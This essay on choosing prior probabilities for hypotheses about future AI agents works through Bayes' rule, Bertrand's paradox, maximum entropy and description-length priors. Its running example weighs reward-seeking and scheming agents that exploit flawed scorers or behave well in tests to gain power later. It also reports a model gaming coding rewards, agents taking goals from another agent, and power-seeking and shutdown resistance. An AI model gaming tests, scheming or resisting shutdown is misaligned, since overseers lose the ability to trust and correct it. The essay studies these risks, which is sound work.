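# Assigning prior probabilities to hypotheses about future advanced AI agents

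## What has to be estimated, and why the candidates are not a random sample

Estimates of the risk from advanced AI concern systems that do not exist yet, so anyone making one has to start with some view of what those systems will be like. Because nobody knows, that view takes the form of probabilities assigned to different hypotheses, for example that a system will do what its developers intended, or that it will pursue something else. Each of these probabilities is a *prior*, the probability a person gives to a hypothesis before taking a stated piece of evidence into account. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes considerable disagreement among researchers over how likely people are to unintentionally build an AI whose goals conflict with theirs.

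### Hypotheses and scenarios

A hypothesis about a future AI agent is a claim about its goals, abilities and behaviour. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses "agent" to mean, very roughly, an AI system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) answers the old objection that software has no goals and that the only goals in play belong to the human operator. It uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which describes a system as wanting and believing things when that description helps to predict what the system will do. The paper points to a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents took up a goal supplied by another AI agent rather than a human. *The behavioral selection model for predicting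 AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems pursue, uses a similarly thin notion. It defines a motivation towards X as whatever in the AI favours actions that the AI believes will lead to X, and does not claim that the network contains a part shaped like a desire. The essay also concedes that this notion can fit any behaviour, since one can always say that an AI wanted, in each situation, to do exactly what it did. A hypothesis about goals is therefore worth stating only if it predicts something about how the agent will behave in situations where nobody has yet tried it.

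An AI agent's abilities are easier to measure than its goals. One common measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that a system still completes about half the time. *Math for AI safety* reports that on one suite of software tasks, the horizon rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026. Goals have no such scale, and their sources are hard to separate. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, describes an agent's goals as generalisations from its training data, two separate kinds of reward-based training, the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and its surroundings. The paper concludes that even in the best case, no human will know a given AI's precise goals. In practice, then, a hypothesis describes a broad class of agents, such as "agents that pursue reward".

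A risk scenario, unlike a hypothesis about an agent, is a course of events. Marklund et al. give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid and maximises a score based on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. This is a hypothesis about an agent. It would become a scenario if we added that the operator gives the agent control of live systems, that the agent finds a destructive way to raise its score, and that no engineer notices in time. Each addition either lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged, so a scenario is never more probable than the hypothesis it contains, however convincing the detail makes it feel.

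Many scenarios can also share one hypothesis. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) observes that stories in which AI wants to get rid of humans commonly assume *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as power and staying in operation. The paper doubts these stories' picture of an agent. It points out that humans don't maximise any single quantity, and argues that truly intelligent agents would have to be as flexible and opportunistic as humans. Whether or not the paper is right, ten stories built on the same assumption are not ten independent reasons for worry, because all ten lose their main support if the assumption fails.

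### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Dividing probability among hypotheses requires a *hypothesis space*, a set of hypotheses that exclude one another and together cover every possibility. When nobody can list every possibility, a *catch-all hypothesis* ("none of the above") must cover the rest. Dividing probability also requires a *measure*, a rule that assigns a weight to each part of the space. Area on a map is a useful analogy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists length, area and volume among the quantities that can satisfy the axioms of probability.

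Papers that model AI risk use quite different hypothesis spaces. In *Friend or Foe* (2025), a designer must decide how much information to give an AI that may or may not be aligned. On one reading of the model, the space has two points, "misaligned" with probability α and "aligned" with probability 1 − α. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), the space is a line. The designer wants the AI's action to match the state of the world, the AI wants an action that misses it by some amount *b*, and the designer has a probability distribution over all values of *b*, which the training procedure generates. "Aligned" is the single point *b* = 0, so the modeller must still decide whether an agent that misses by a small amount counts as safe or dangerous. The two-point version makes that decision in advance.

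The axioms of probability require only that no weight be negative, that the whole space have a total weight of 1, and that the weight of a region equal the sum of the weights of its parts. Many assignments meet these conditions, so any rule for choosing the starting weights needs a separate defence. Two such rules are the principle of indifference, which gives all possibilities equal shares, and description-length priors, which give larger shares to hypotheses that a shorter program can express.

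What probability theory does settle is how the weights should change. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability that the evidence would turn up if the hypothesis were true. The *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis after one has taken the evidence into account. For two hypotheses A and B and evidence E, Bayes' rule in its odds form is:

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

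The last factor is the *likelihood ratio*. *Bayes' Theorem* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) states that evidence bears on a hypothesis only if it can discriminate between the hypothesis being true and being false. If E is equally probable under A and B, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

### Three hypotheses about one agent

Suppose a company is about to finish training a coding agent by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts programming tasks, an automatic scorer grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The company considers three hypotheses about the finished agent. It may have the *intended goals* and try to do what its developers and users ask. It may be *reward-seeking* and care about the score itself. Or it may have a *hidden long-term goal* and behave well in training to gain power later. Researchers call this last kind of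 agent a *schemer*. The company assigns the hypotheses prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which are invented for this example.

The company now runs an ordinary test, in which the scoring is sound and the agent has nothing to gain from misconduct, and the agent behaves well. An agent with the intended goals would do so because its users want working code, a reward-seeker because working code earns the score, and a schemer because it wants the company to release it. Good behavior is equally likely under all three hypotheses, so the probabilities remain 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a hundred more tests of the same sort would not change them. *From personas to intentions*, which calls for a science of what motivates AI models, warns that training may improve a model's results on safety evaluations without changing its motives.

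In the next test, the scorer has a flaw, and the agent exploits it. The company had estimated a 2% chance that an agent with the intended goals would do this, perhaps because it misread the instructions. It had estimated 40% for a reward-seeker, and not higher, because such an agent might overlook the flaw or suspect a trap. It had estimated 10% for a schemer, because an agent that wants to be released has reason to avoid being caught cheating.

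| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the exploit | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goals | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Reward-seeking | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Hidden long-term goal | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.18, and dividing each by 0.18 gives the posteriors (which sum to slightly more than 1 because of rounding). In odds form, the prior odds of reward-seeking relative to the intended goals were 0.8 to 1, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 20 gives posterior odds of 16 to 1.

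The probability of the hidden goal fell from 0.10 to about 0.06, even though the exploit was five times as likely under it as under the intended goals. The exploit was so much more likely under reward-seeking that both of the other hypotheses became less probable. If the agent had left the flawed scorer alone, the probability of the hidden goal would have risen slightly, to 0.11, because a careful schemer would be expected to show restraint.

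The result also depends heavily on the priors. A more trusting company with priors of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 would still assign a probability of 0.42 to the intended goals after seeing the same exploit and using the same likelihoods.

### Whose uncertainty the prior expresses

A prior of 0.4 that a future AI agent is reward-seeking is a *credence*, the term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses for a degree of belief. It is not a measured frequency, because the future agents don't exist yet and can't be counted. A credence has to belong to somebody, and here it could belong to at least two parties, the person assessing the agent or the agent itself, because the agent has beliefs of its own.

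Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) address this question in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, where they try to define how badly an agent must perform for the result to count as a catastrophe. Their model has three unknowns: how the environment responds to actions, what state it is in when the agent arrives, and what the designer really wants. They say that people commonly interpret a prior over such unknowns as the agent's initial uncertainty. They took a similar approach in an earlier paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, where the environment and the designer's true preferences were random because the agent did not know them. In the later paper, the prior represents the designer's uncertainty instead.

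Their reason is that an agent's prior is usually a component that the designer installs. The prior helps produce the behaviour being evaluated, so it makes little sense to judge the behaviour by it. An agent that is certain its users would welcome the loss of their savings would do very well if judged by its own beliefs, even if it lost those savings. Anyone who wants to know when misaligned agents cause catastrophes must therefore judge them by the beliefs of the designer or a third party. This seems right for risk estimates. The agent's beliefs still matter, but as part of a hypothesis about the agent.

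Marklund and colleagues divide the designer's uncertainty into two kinds. *Empirical uncertainty* is ignorance of facts, such as how the environment will respond to an action. *Specification uncertainty* remains even when the designer knows all the facts. Given enough time, the designer could write a computer program that fully describes the environment, but cannot say beforehand which program it will be. Marklund and colleagues count all uncertainty about the designer's own preferences as specification uncertainty, assuming that people could in principle specify what they want. That is a strong assumption, since people often discover what they want only after seeing a result.

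Their prior covers the world and the designer's wishes but has no separate distribution over the agent's goals. The same split applies fairly naturally to those goals. Part of the company's 0.4 probability for reward-seeking reflects ignorance of how this sort of training shapes motives, which experiments could reduce. Another part may exist only because the company has not yet decided how its scorer will work, and that part will shrink once the company writes the scorer. An outside regulator who has seen neither the experiments nor the plans can reasonably hold a different prior about the same agent.

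### Selection of agents and selection of hypotheses

Future AI agents will not be a random sample of all possible agents, so we can't set a prior just by finding the share of possible agents that have dangerous goals. Nor can we just divide probability among the published hypotheses, because these, for separate reasons, are not a random sample of the true possibilities.

*Selection of agents* is the process by which training, testing and markets determine which possible AI systems come to exist. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a coding agent whose reward depends partly on how many test cases it passes, some of which contain errors. An agent that cares only about passing the correct cases will score lower than one that also satisfies the faulty ones, so training pushes towards the second. Developers can then add selection pressure by offering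 the agent a high reward for doing something harmful and seeing whether it accepts. An agent that simply seeks reward accepts and is detected, while one that wants above all to be deployed may decline and pass the test.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 900 of 1,000 possible agents have unintended goals. If training and testing let through 1% of those and half of the other 100, then 9 of the 59 survivors have unintended goals, or about 15%. If a badly flawed scorer instead lets through 20% of the agents with unintended goals and 5% of the others, the figure is 97%. Using the initial 90% as a prior for the finished agent would far overestimate the chance of unintended goals in the first case and underestimate it in the second. The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the chance of getting through in place of the likelihood, and the essay itself draws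 a rough comparison with Bayesian updating.

*Selection of hypotheses* is the process by which people state, publish and consider some descriptions of future agents and not others. It doesn't change the agents themselves. For example, the same essay sorted the motives that training favours most into a few classes, but left out what might happen when an AI reflects on its own goals and revises them. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, the author regrets the omission, which a reader had pointed out, and says that reflection "might be the dominant cause of AI motivations". Anyone who had taken the original list as complete would have given agents shaped by reflection no probability, only because one writer hadn't covered them.

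Omitting a hypothesis also distorts the probabilities of those that remain. The company's three candidates leave out what the essay calls a *kludge*, a patchwork of narrow habits that together earn high scores without any general wish for reward. Such a model is plausible, since according to the essay, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found an experimental model that cares about gaming the reward in coding tasks and behaves well in chat. Suppose the company gives kludges a prior of 0.2, scales its other priors down in proportion, and judges a kludge as likely as a reward-seeker to exploit the flawed scorer. After the exploit, the probability of reward-seeking is 0.57, rather than the 0.89 it was with three candidates, and the probability of a kludge is 0.36. This affects what the company should expect next. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that a competent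 reward-seeker would find new and creative routes to reward as its abilities grew, while a kludge tuned to its training tasks probably would not.

Correcting for one kind of selection does not correct for the other. A company might understand exactly how training filters the three sorts of agent on its list and still be wrong because the list is incomplete. Or it might have an excellent list but assign probabilities as though training picked from it at random. The two errors can also compound. Developers write tests for the kinds of misconduct they have thought of, so an agent of a kind nobody has described is more likely to pass.

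## Choosing the hypotheses and how to weight them

The company with the coding agent made up its priors. To avoid this, it needs a rule that turns a list of hypotheses, and what little it knows, into starting weights. Several such rules exist, but all of them leave some choice to the user, and for future AI agents that choice can determine the answer.

### The principle of indifference

The oldest rule is the *principle of indifference*, named by the economist John Maynard Keynes. It assigns every possibility the same probability and is meant for cases where nobody knows of anything that favours one over another. It works well for coins and games of chance and, as Drory notes in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015), for counting configurations in statistical mechanics. A die is the ideal case, because everyone would list the same six faces and no face differs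 from the others in a way that affects the throw.

There is no agreed list of an agent's possible goals. Under indifference, each of the company's three hypotheses gets probability 1/3, including the hypothesis that the agent has the intended goals. If the company adds a fourth hypothesis, the kludge of narrow habits, the probability of the intended goals drops to 1/4. If it asks only whether the agent has the intended goals or some other goals, that probability rises to 1/2. The probability changes with the list of hypotheses, even though nothing about the agent has changed. Counting arguments, which infer an AI's likely goals from the number of possible ones, also depend on what counts as one possibility.

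Hypotheses that differ by degree are even harder to weight, because nobody can list them all. For example, suppose an agent's actions miss what its designer wants by some amount *b* between 0 and 1, and the harm it does is *b*². Harm is below 0.25 whenever *b* is below 0.5, so the probability of this is 1/2 if all values of *b* are equally likely, but 1/4 if all levels of harm are equally likely. Someone who knows nothing about *b*, and therefore nothing about *b*², cannot treat all values of both as equally likely.

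### Bertrand's chord problem

The best-known example of this trouble comes from geometry. In the 1880s the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand considered an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle. He asked how likely a randomly drawn chord, a straight line joining two points of the circle, is to be longer than a side of the triangle, and he reached three different answers. Each side lies half a radius from the centre, so a chord is longer than a side exactly when it passes closer to the centre than that.

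Suppose we fix one end of the chord, place a corner of the triangle there, and choose the chord's direction at random. The two sides of the triangle that meet at this corner divide the 180 degrees of possible directions into three equal angles. The chord is longer than a side only if it runs through the middle angle, so the probability is 1/3.

Suppose instead that we fix the chord's direction and choose its distance from the centre at random, anywhere from zero to one radius. The chord is longer than a side if that distance is less than half a radius, so the probability is 1/2.

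Or we could choose the chord's midpoint at random from the area of the circle. (Every point inside the circle except the center is the midpoint of exactly one chord.) The chord is longer than a side if its midpoint falls inside a circle with the same center and half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each calculation treats all possibilities alike, but the possibilities are angles in one, distances in another and points in the third. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that many more answers are defensible. Under its interpretation, indifference requires only that rotating the circle leave the probabilities unchanged. For any number *p* from 0 to 1, some distribution of chords meets this condition and gives the answer *p*. The paper describes the principle as a tool that narrows down the distributions but sometimes leaves many possible,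 and it doesn't present this result as a paradox.

### Counting survivors

The same fault appears in forecasts about AI. The online post *i believe some ai doomers are overconfident* argues that people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50% are too sure of themselves. One commenter on the post argued that the outcome is unpredictable once transformative AI arrives, so survival should get no special treatment and humanity has a 50/50 chance.

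Another commenter answered with a deliberately bad argument of the same form. If all bets are off, the number of people alive afterwards is equally likely to be anything from 0 to N, where N is the population of an intergalactic civilisation, so the chance that nobody survives is almost zero. Even with N at eight billion, roughly today's population, the chance of extinction is about one in eight billion, compared with one in two on the original argument.

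The same commenter suggested another version, in which each person has an independent 50% chance of survival. Extinction is again practically impossible, but in a population of eight billion, the number of survivors will almost certainly fall within a few hundred thousand of four billion. The chance that fewer than one billion survive is practically zero, whereas the uniform prior over the number of survivors puts it at 1/8.

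The first commenter replied that major forces have wiped out whole species before, and that an AI that killed half of humanity would make little sense. This is a fair reason to reject independent coin flips, since people's fates in such a catastrophe would be closely linked. But it is also a claim about how catastrophes work, and the 50/50 estimate was supposed to avoid such claims.

### Symmetry

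One response to Bertrand is that "at random" is ambiguous and that he combined several questions, each with its own answer. Another is that the question has a single answer, which we can find by using the information more carefully. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, calls these the Distinction strategy and the Well-posing strategy, and argues that they are the only two ways to resolve the paradox. The physicist Edwin Jaynes is the main defender of the Well-posing strategy.

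In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) considered a probability problem in which someone tosses long straws onto a circle. The problem does not specify the circle's size or exact position. Jaynes argued that if the problem has a definite answer, a small change in either cannot affect that answer, because two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities.

He described each chord by its midpoint. Since no direction is special, the probability density *f* of a midpoint can depend only on its distance *r* from the centre. The requirement that size make no difference then forces the density into the form

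f(r) = q r^(q−2) / (2πR^q)

where R is the circle's radius and *q* is some positive number. The chance of a midpoint within half a radius of the centre works out at (1/2)^q, so *q* = 1 gives Bertrand's 1/2 and *q* = 2 gives his 1/4. Choosing the direction at random, which gave 1/3, produces a density of a different shape, and Jaynes rejected it at this point. He then considered one straw lying across two overlapping circles of the same size. The straw's midpoint is at different distances from the two centres, and the probabilities agree for both circles only if *q* = 1. On this argument, the answer is 1/2.

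Jaynes and a colleague tested this by tossing broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and 128 successful tosses fitted the predicted distribution. He explained the fit by noting that any other distribution of straws would produce different results on circles in slightly different places, and a person who can barely hit the circle lacks the skill to produce such differences consistently.

Drory showed that Jaynes's answer depends on making the chords by tossing straws. Suppose we instead stick each straw on a dart, throw the dart, and turn the straw until the dart marks the middle of the chord. If the circle moves slightly, the midpoint stays where it was and the chord changes. Requiring that position make no difference then gives *q* = 2 and an answer of 1/4. Using a spinner to choose a point on the circle and then a direction gives 1/3, again with no preferred direction, size or position.

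Drory also stood a thin stick on its end at a random point of a circle and let it fall. In 700 attempts the stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of the resulting chords (0.339) were longer than the triangle's side. Experiments can therefore support 1/2 or 1/3, depending on how the experimenter produces the chords.

A symmetry argument thus needs a description of the process that produces the cases. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) similarly argues that the principle of indifference works if the question is unambiguous and we apply the principle at the level where the randomness occurs. For AI agents, some of the randomness occurs in training, for example when developers set a network's initial weights at random. But we can't infer anything about goals from equal probabilities for initial weights until somebody works out which weights lead to which goals.

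There is also no obvious symmetry between good and bad goals. "Aligned" and "misaligned" would each deserve a probability of 1/2 if we could swap the labels without changing anything we know, but we know that developers are trying to build aligned agents, often with flawed scorers.

### Maximum entropy

Jaynes proposed another method for cases where some information is available. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, recommends the prior that assumes the least beyond what is known. He measures this with *entropy*, which for probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is

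H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is highest when all the probabilities are equal, and zero when one of them is 1. To apply the *principle of maximum entropy*, we express what we know as constraints on the probabilities and then choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy them. With no constraints, every hypothesis on the list gets the same probability, as it does under indifference.

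Suppose the company knows from earlier training runs that 10% of such agents exploit a flawed scorer. Given the likelihoods it has already estimated for the three hypotheses, its priors must now satisfy

0.02 × P(intended) + 0.40 × P(reward-seeking) + 0.10 × P(hidden goal) = 0.10

Many sets of priors do so. The set with the highest entropy is about 0.49, 0.13 and 0.37.

The probability of a hidden goal is now 0.37, although the company has learned nothing that points to schemers. An exploit rate of only 10% makes reward-seeking less likely, and the method spreads the probability it loses over the other hypotheses on the list. The result still depends on how the company divides up the hypotheses. If it splits schemers into those that want power for themselves and those that want it for their successors, and gives each a 10% chance of an exploit, the same calculation gives schemers a total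 probability of 0.54.

The method also accepts only what Jaynes calls *testable* information, meaning that for any proposed prior, we can determine unambiguously whether the prior agrees with it. A known average is testable. His example of information too vague to use is that someone named Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that a quantity might be greater than 100. Even if we respect Jones's judgement, we can't turn his pleasure into an equation. Much of what people know about future AI is similarly vague, such as that an experienced researcher finds some scenario worrying, or that training resembles evolution in certain respects.

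Jaynes acknowledged that the method gives reliable predictions only for quantities whose probability is concentrated in a narrow range. In statistical mechanics this happens because the number of microscopic states is enormous, and the relative width of the range is typically about 10⁻¹². A list of three or four hypotheses about an agent doesn't produce a comparable concentration. Jaynes also acknowledged that for continuous quantities the result changes with the choice of parameter, as it did with *b* and *b*². He proposed adding symmetry arguments, which again require us to know something about the process.

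### Description length

A *description-length prior* gives simpler hypotheses more weight. Let K(h) be the length in bits of the shortest computer program that expresses hypothesis h. The prior gives h a weight of 2^(−K(h)), so each additional bit halves the weight. As long as no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, even for infinitely many hypotheses. The prior also depends less on how the hypotheses are listed, because dividing a hypothesis into detailed variants doesn't generally increase its total weight when each variant takes more bits to describe.

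The prior requires choosing a programming language, and a hypothesis that is short in one language may be long in another. No general procedure can calculate K, so anyone who applies the prior to real hypotheses has to estimate how simple they are.

The *invariance theorem* limits how much the choice of language can matter. Suppose we have a program in language V and want to run it in language U. We can put a translator in front of it, a fixed program that lets U run anything written in V. The shortest program in U is therefore at most longer by the length of the translator. The same holds in the other direction, so if *c* is the length of the longer of the two translators,

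|K_U(h) − K_V(h)| ≤ c

for every hypothesis *h*. The constant *c* depends on the two languages and not on the hypothesis. With enough evidence to distinguish the hypotheses, a fixed number of bits eventually stops mattering. With little evidence it can matter enormously. A translator of 100 bits, about the size of a dozen characters of text, allows the weight of a hypothesis to differ between the languages by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

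Much smaller differences are enough to reverse a risk estimate. Suppose that all our models of the future fall into two clusters. The high-risk models give a catastrophe a probability of 0.8, and the low-risk models give it 0.05. In language A, the high-risk cluster has a description ten bits shorter than the other. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, the prior odds are 1,024 to 1 in its favour, and the total probability of catastrophe is

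(1,024/1,025) × 0.8 + (1/1,025) × 0.05 ≈ 0.80

In language B, the low-risk cluster has the ten-bit advantage, and the same calculation gives about 0.05. Two people with the same information and the same rule would report risks of 80% and 5%. This violates Jaynes's requirement that people with the same information assign the same probabilities.

Evidence can remove the difference if the clusters predict different things. The table shows the effect of accumulating evidence for the low-risk models. One bit of evidence is an observation twice as likely under the low-risk models as under the high-risk ones.

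| Evidence for the low-risk models | Combined likelihood ratio | Total risk in language A | Total risk in language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 5 bits | 32 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 15 bits | 32,768 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Twenty independent observations, each twice as likely under the low-risk models, would settle the question in their favor. If both clusters predict the same observations, those observations will never change the clusters' relative odds, and the top row will continue to hold.

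### Evidence that fits both frameworks

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, argues that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are not *canonical*, meaning that they are not stable across reasonable scientific frameworks given the available evidence. The chance that a huge asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, because everyone accepts the same orbital mechanics and routine observations bring everyone's estimates closer together. The author believes that a precise probability of doom from AI mainly reflects the framework of the person who gives it.

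The essay's example is a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. Bostrom compared building advanced AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Yudkowsky responded with a mocking parable about an "Asteroid of Immortality". The essay describes two imaginary programming languages, one that expresses Yudkowsky's concepts briefly and one that does the same for Bostrom's. The example is awkward because their dispute is mainly about how to decide, given a probability of catastrophe. Bostrom's analysis takes that probability as an input and considers values from 1% to 99%, as a footnote acknowledges.

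The essay mainly argues that another year without a catastrophe fits both frameworks equally well, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 and the prior odds never change much. It calls this *evidential screening* and connects it to the economist Charles Manski's idea of *partial identification*, in which data confine a quantity to a range without fixing its value. A theorem in the appendix shows that if the evidence barely discriminates and the two languages strongly favour opposite clusters, the two totals will differ by almost the whole distance between the clusters, which is 0.75 in the example above.

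The theorem seems right, but it assumes both conditions, and the essay doesn't establish either for AI. Nobody has worked out how many bits the two frameworks need, and the author says only that one scenario is "perhaps" shorter in one language and longer in the other. The invariance theorem can't fill this gap, because it only limits how much description lengths can differ between two languages, and the lengths could be equal even if that limit is high.

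The author's claim that we could observe a thousand years of safe AI without washing out our priors is also too broad. Suppose a high-risk model predicts a 1% chance of catastrophe every year. Its probability of a thousand safe years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so those years would be more than fourteen bits of evidence favoring a model in which catastrophe is practically impossible over the high-risk one. The claim does hold for a model in which the danger begins only when AI reaches some threshold. If AI stayed below that threshold for the thousand years, their safety would not be evidence for or against that model.

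### Evidence read in opposite directions

The essay argues that clearer evidence may not settle disagreements about risk, because people with different frameworks may draw opposite conclusions from the same event. Suppose an AI company releases a model that finds many unknown security flaws in software. One person concludes that AI abilities are outrunning our ability to control them, and raises their estimate of the risk. Another expects the release to prompt governments to regulate in time, and lowers theirs. The essay models the gap between two such people's estimates as a random walk, in which some observations narrow the gap and others widen it.

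How long agreement takes depends on what share of observations narrow the gap. Suppose the gap is 20 bits and each observation narrows or widens it by one bit. If 60% of observations narrow it, agreement takes 100 observations on average, and if only 51% do, it takes 1,000. The author describes this growth as superexponential, but in this standard calculation the average waiting time is only inversely proportional to the margin over 50%. If only 40% of observations narrow the gap, the chance that it ever closes is about 3 in 10,000.

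This model fits human arguments fairly well, but it is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim to describe perfect Bayesian reasoners. Earlier in the appendix, both reasoners compute the same likelihood for any given model, whatever language they use, so the gap between their log-odds on any two models never changes. They can update in opposite directions only about broad groups of models, because they weight the members of a group differently. Evidence that discriminates among those members tends to reduce the difference in weights, so permanent disagreement again requires evidence that does not discriminate among them.

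Nielsen and Stewart proved that rational agents who see the same evidence can polarise permanently. Their result has been applied to the case where each agent's prior gives zero probability to the mechanism that the other considers central. A description-length prior, by contrast, gives some positive probability to every hypothesis that a program can express.

### Defining "permanent loss"

The essay also raises a problem with the common definition of existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. To estimate its probability by simulation, we need a program that reads each simulated future and determines whether it contains such a loss. But the program has to stop reading at some point, and humanity might recover or collapse for good after that.

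A theorem sets a minimum on the error of any program that classifies simulated futures. A future can run until the program gives its verdict and then end in a way that makes the verdict wrong. The shortest description of this future is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the program. If the program has length K, a description-length prior must therefore give the misclassified future a weight of at least about 2^(−K), reduced by a fixed factor. A longer program can make this guaranteed error smaller but not eliminate it.

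This limit is extremely weak for practical estimates. For a program of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, the guaranteed error is no more than roughly 10⁻³⁰¹. The author warns that a simple definition will misclassify "a vast number" of futures, but their total weight could still be negligible. According to a further result in the appendix, a program that correctly classifies every future up to a given level of complexity would need information that no computation can supply, but a risk estimate doesn't require perfect classification.

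Many forecasts don't have this problem. Whether fewer than a million people are alive in 2100 depends on a finite stretch of history, so a program could check it. The author aims this part of the argument at broader definitions, where it has some force. Two people who mean different things by "permanent loss" may report different probabilities without disagreeing about what will happen.

### Whether everyday evidence discriminates

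One reader objected to the essay by imagining a planet that no meteor has ever hit, whose intelligent inhabitants see a Moon-sized one heading for them. They could use physics and geology to predict the result, even without a precedent. The reader thought the same was true of AI. Ordinary observation teaches us an enormous amount about algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and people who argue about AI risk appeal to models of these same subjects. An ideal reasoner could use this evidence to remove the influence of any relevant prior, and could even simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence.

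The author replied that the inhabitants of the planet agree about how meteors work, whereas people dispute the mechanism in the case of AI. A lot of data does not help to decide between a theory of doom through deceptive AI and a theory of safety through stable institutions if both theories predict all of it. As for the simulations, unlimited computing power would let a reasoner calculate its prior exactly but would not supply the missing evidence. Even a perfect prediction of every atom would leave open whether the result counts as doom.

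The author admitted that the frameworks may predict some things with different accuracy, but argued that successful models are modular, so a defender of either theory can adopt whatever account of present-day AI works best and keep the original view of how things end. This is possible, but a description-length prior penalizes it because the ending must then be stated separately, which takes additional bits. A theory that derives both the present evidence and the ending from the same assumptions can be shorter. The extra length could be two bits or two hundred, depending on the theories, and neither side calculated it.

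The reader seems to be right on the general point that people treat everyday developments as evidence about these theories. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* describes an increasingly common view that the behaviour of language models and the gradual improvement of AI have counted against Yudkowsky's models. Anyone who disputes this view has to argue about likelihoods, because the dispute is over what those models predicted.

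The essay's proposed remedy also assumes that evidence can distinguish between the rival views. The remedy is for rival camps to agree in advance on an observable event that would precede a catastrophe, and on which way that event should move their estimates. The essay's example is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. If the camps predict different rates for such an event, even its absence is informative.

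The information may come slowly, however. Suppose the high-risk models give the event a 50% chance each year and the low-risk models give it 5%. A year without the event is then 1.9 times as likely under the low-risk models, which gives slightly less than one bit of evidence in their favor. Accumulating the 20 bits that brought the two estimates together in the table would take about 22 such years, so the choice of language could still dominate an estimate needed this year.

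## What follows if a future agent's goals are treated as random

The company can't use any of these rules to determine what its agent will want. Several writers have argued that we can predict some of an agent's behavior without knowing its goals, because agents with almost any goals would behave alike in some ways. If they are right, we could treat an agent's goals as a random draw from all possible goals and still expect it, for example, to resist shutdown.

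### The space of possible minds

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that we shouldn't expect an unfamiliar mind to resemble ours. He asked readers to imagine a map of all possible minds, where humans fill a tiny circle inside a slightly larger one that holds all biological life, and other kinds of mind take up the rest. He illustrated the mistake with old science-fiction magazine covers that show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently assumed that a giant insect would find a human attractive, without considering why it would.

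Bostrom (2012) made the idea more precise in *The Superintelligent Will*. His *orthogonality thesis* is that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be, meaning the thing it wants for its own sake. A very intelligent AI might want only to count the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could have that skill and still ignore morality, even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them.

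The thesis covers which combinations are possible but not how probable they are, and the map doesn't assign them probabilities either. Bostrom did not treat all goals as equally likely. He thought that an AI that counts sand would be easier to build than one with human values. He also thought that we could sometimes predict an agent's goals, because its designers had either managed to give it the goals they chose or copied it from a human brain.

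Bostrom's other way of predicting behaviour is the instrumental convergence thesis. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue things such as survival, because these would be useful for a wide range of final goals and situations. For example, an agent that wants to count grains of sand next year will count more of them if it still exists then and nobody has changed its goal.

Two philosophers argue that something can be useful to an agent without the agent being likely to pursue it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to get it because he values the time it would take more. Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Thorstad's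 example relies on scruples that we have no reason to expect in an agent with random goals. Gallow's applies more widely, since almost any agent has to give something up to pursue power and may fail to gain it.

### What "most reward functions" means

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states the thesis mathematically. In its model, an agent moves among a finite number of states. A *reward function* assigns each state a number, which is the reward the agent receives for each step it spends there. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. An optimal agent moves to maximize its total discounted reward.

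Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve the goals it might have:

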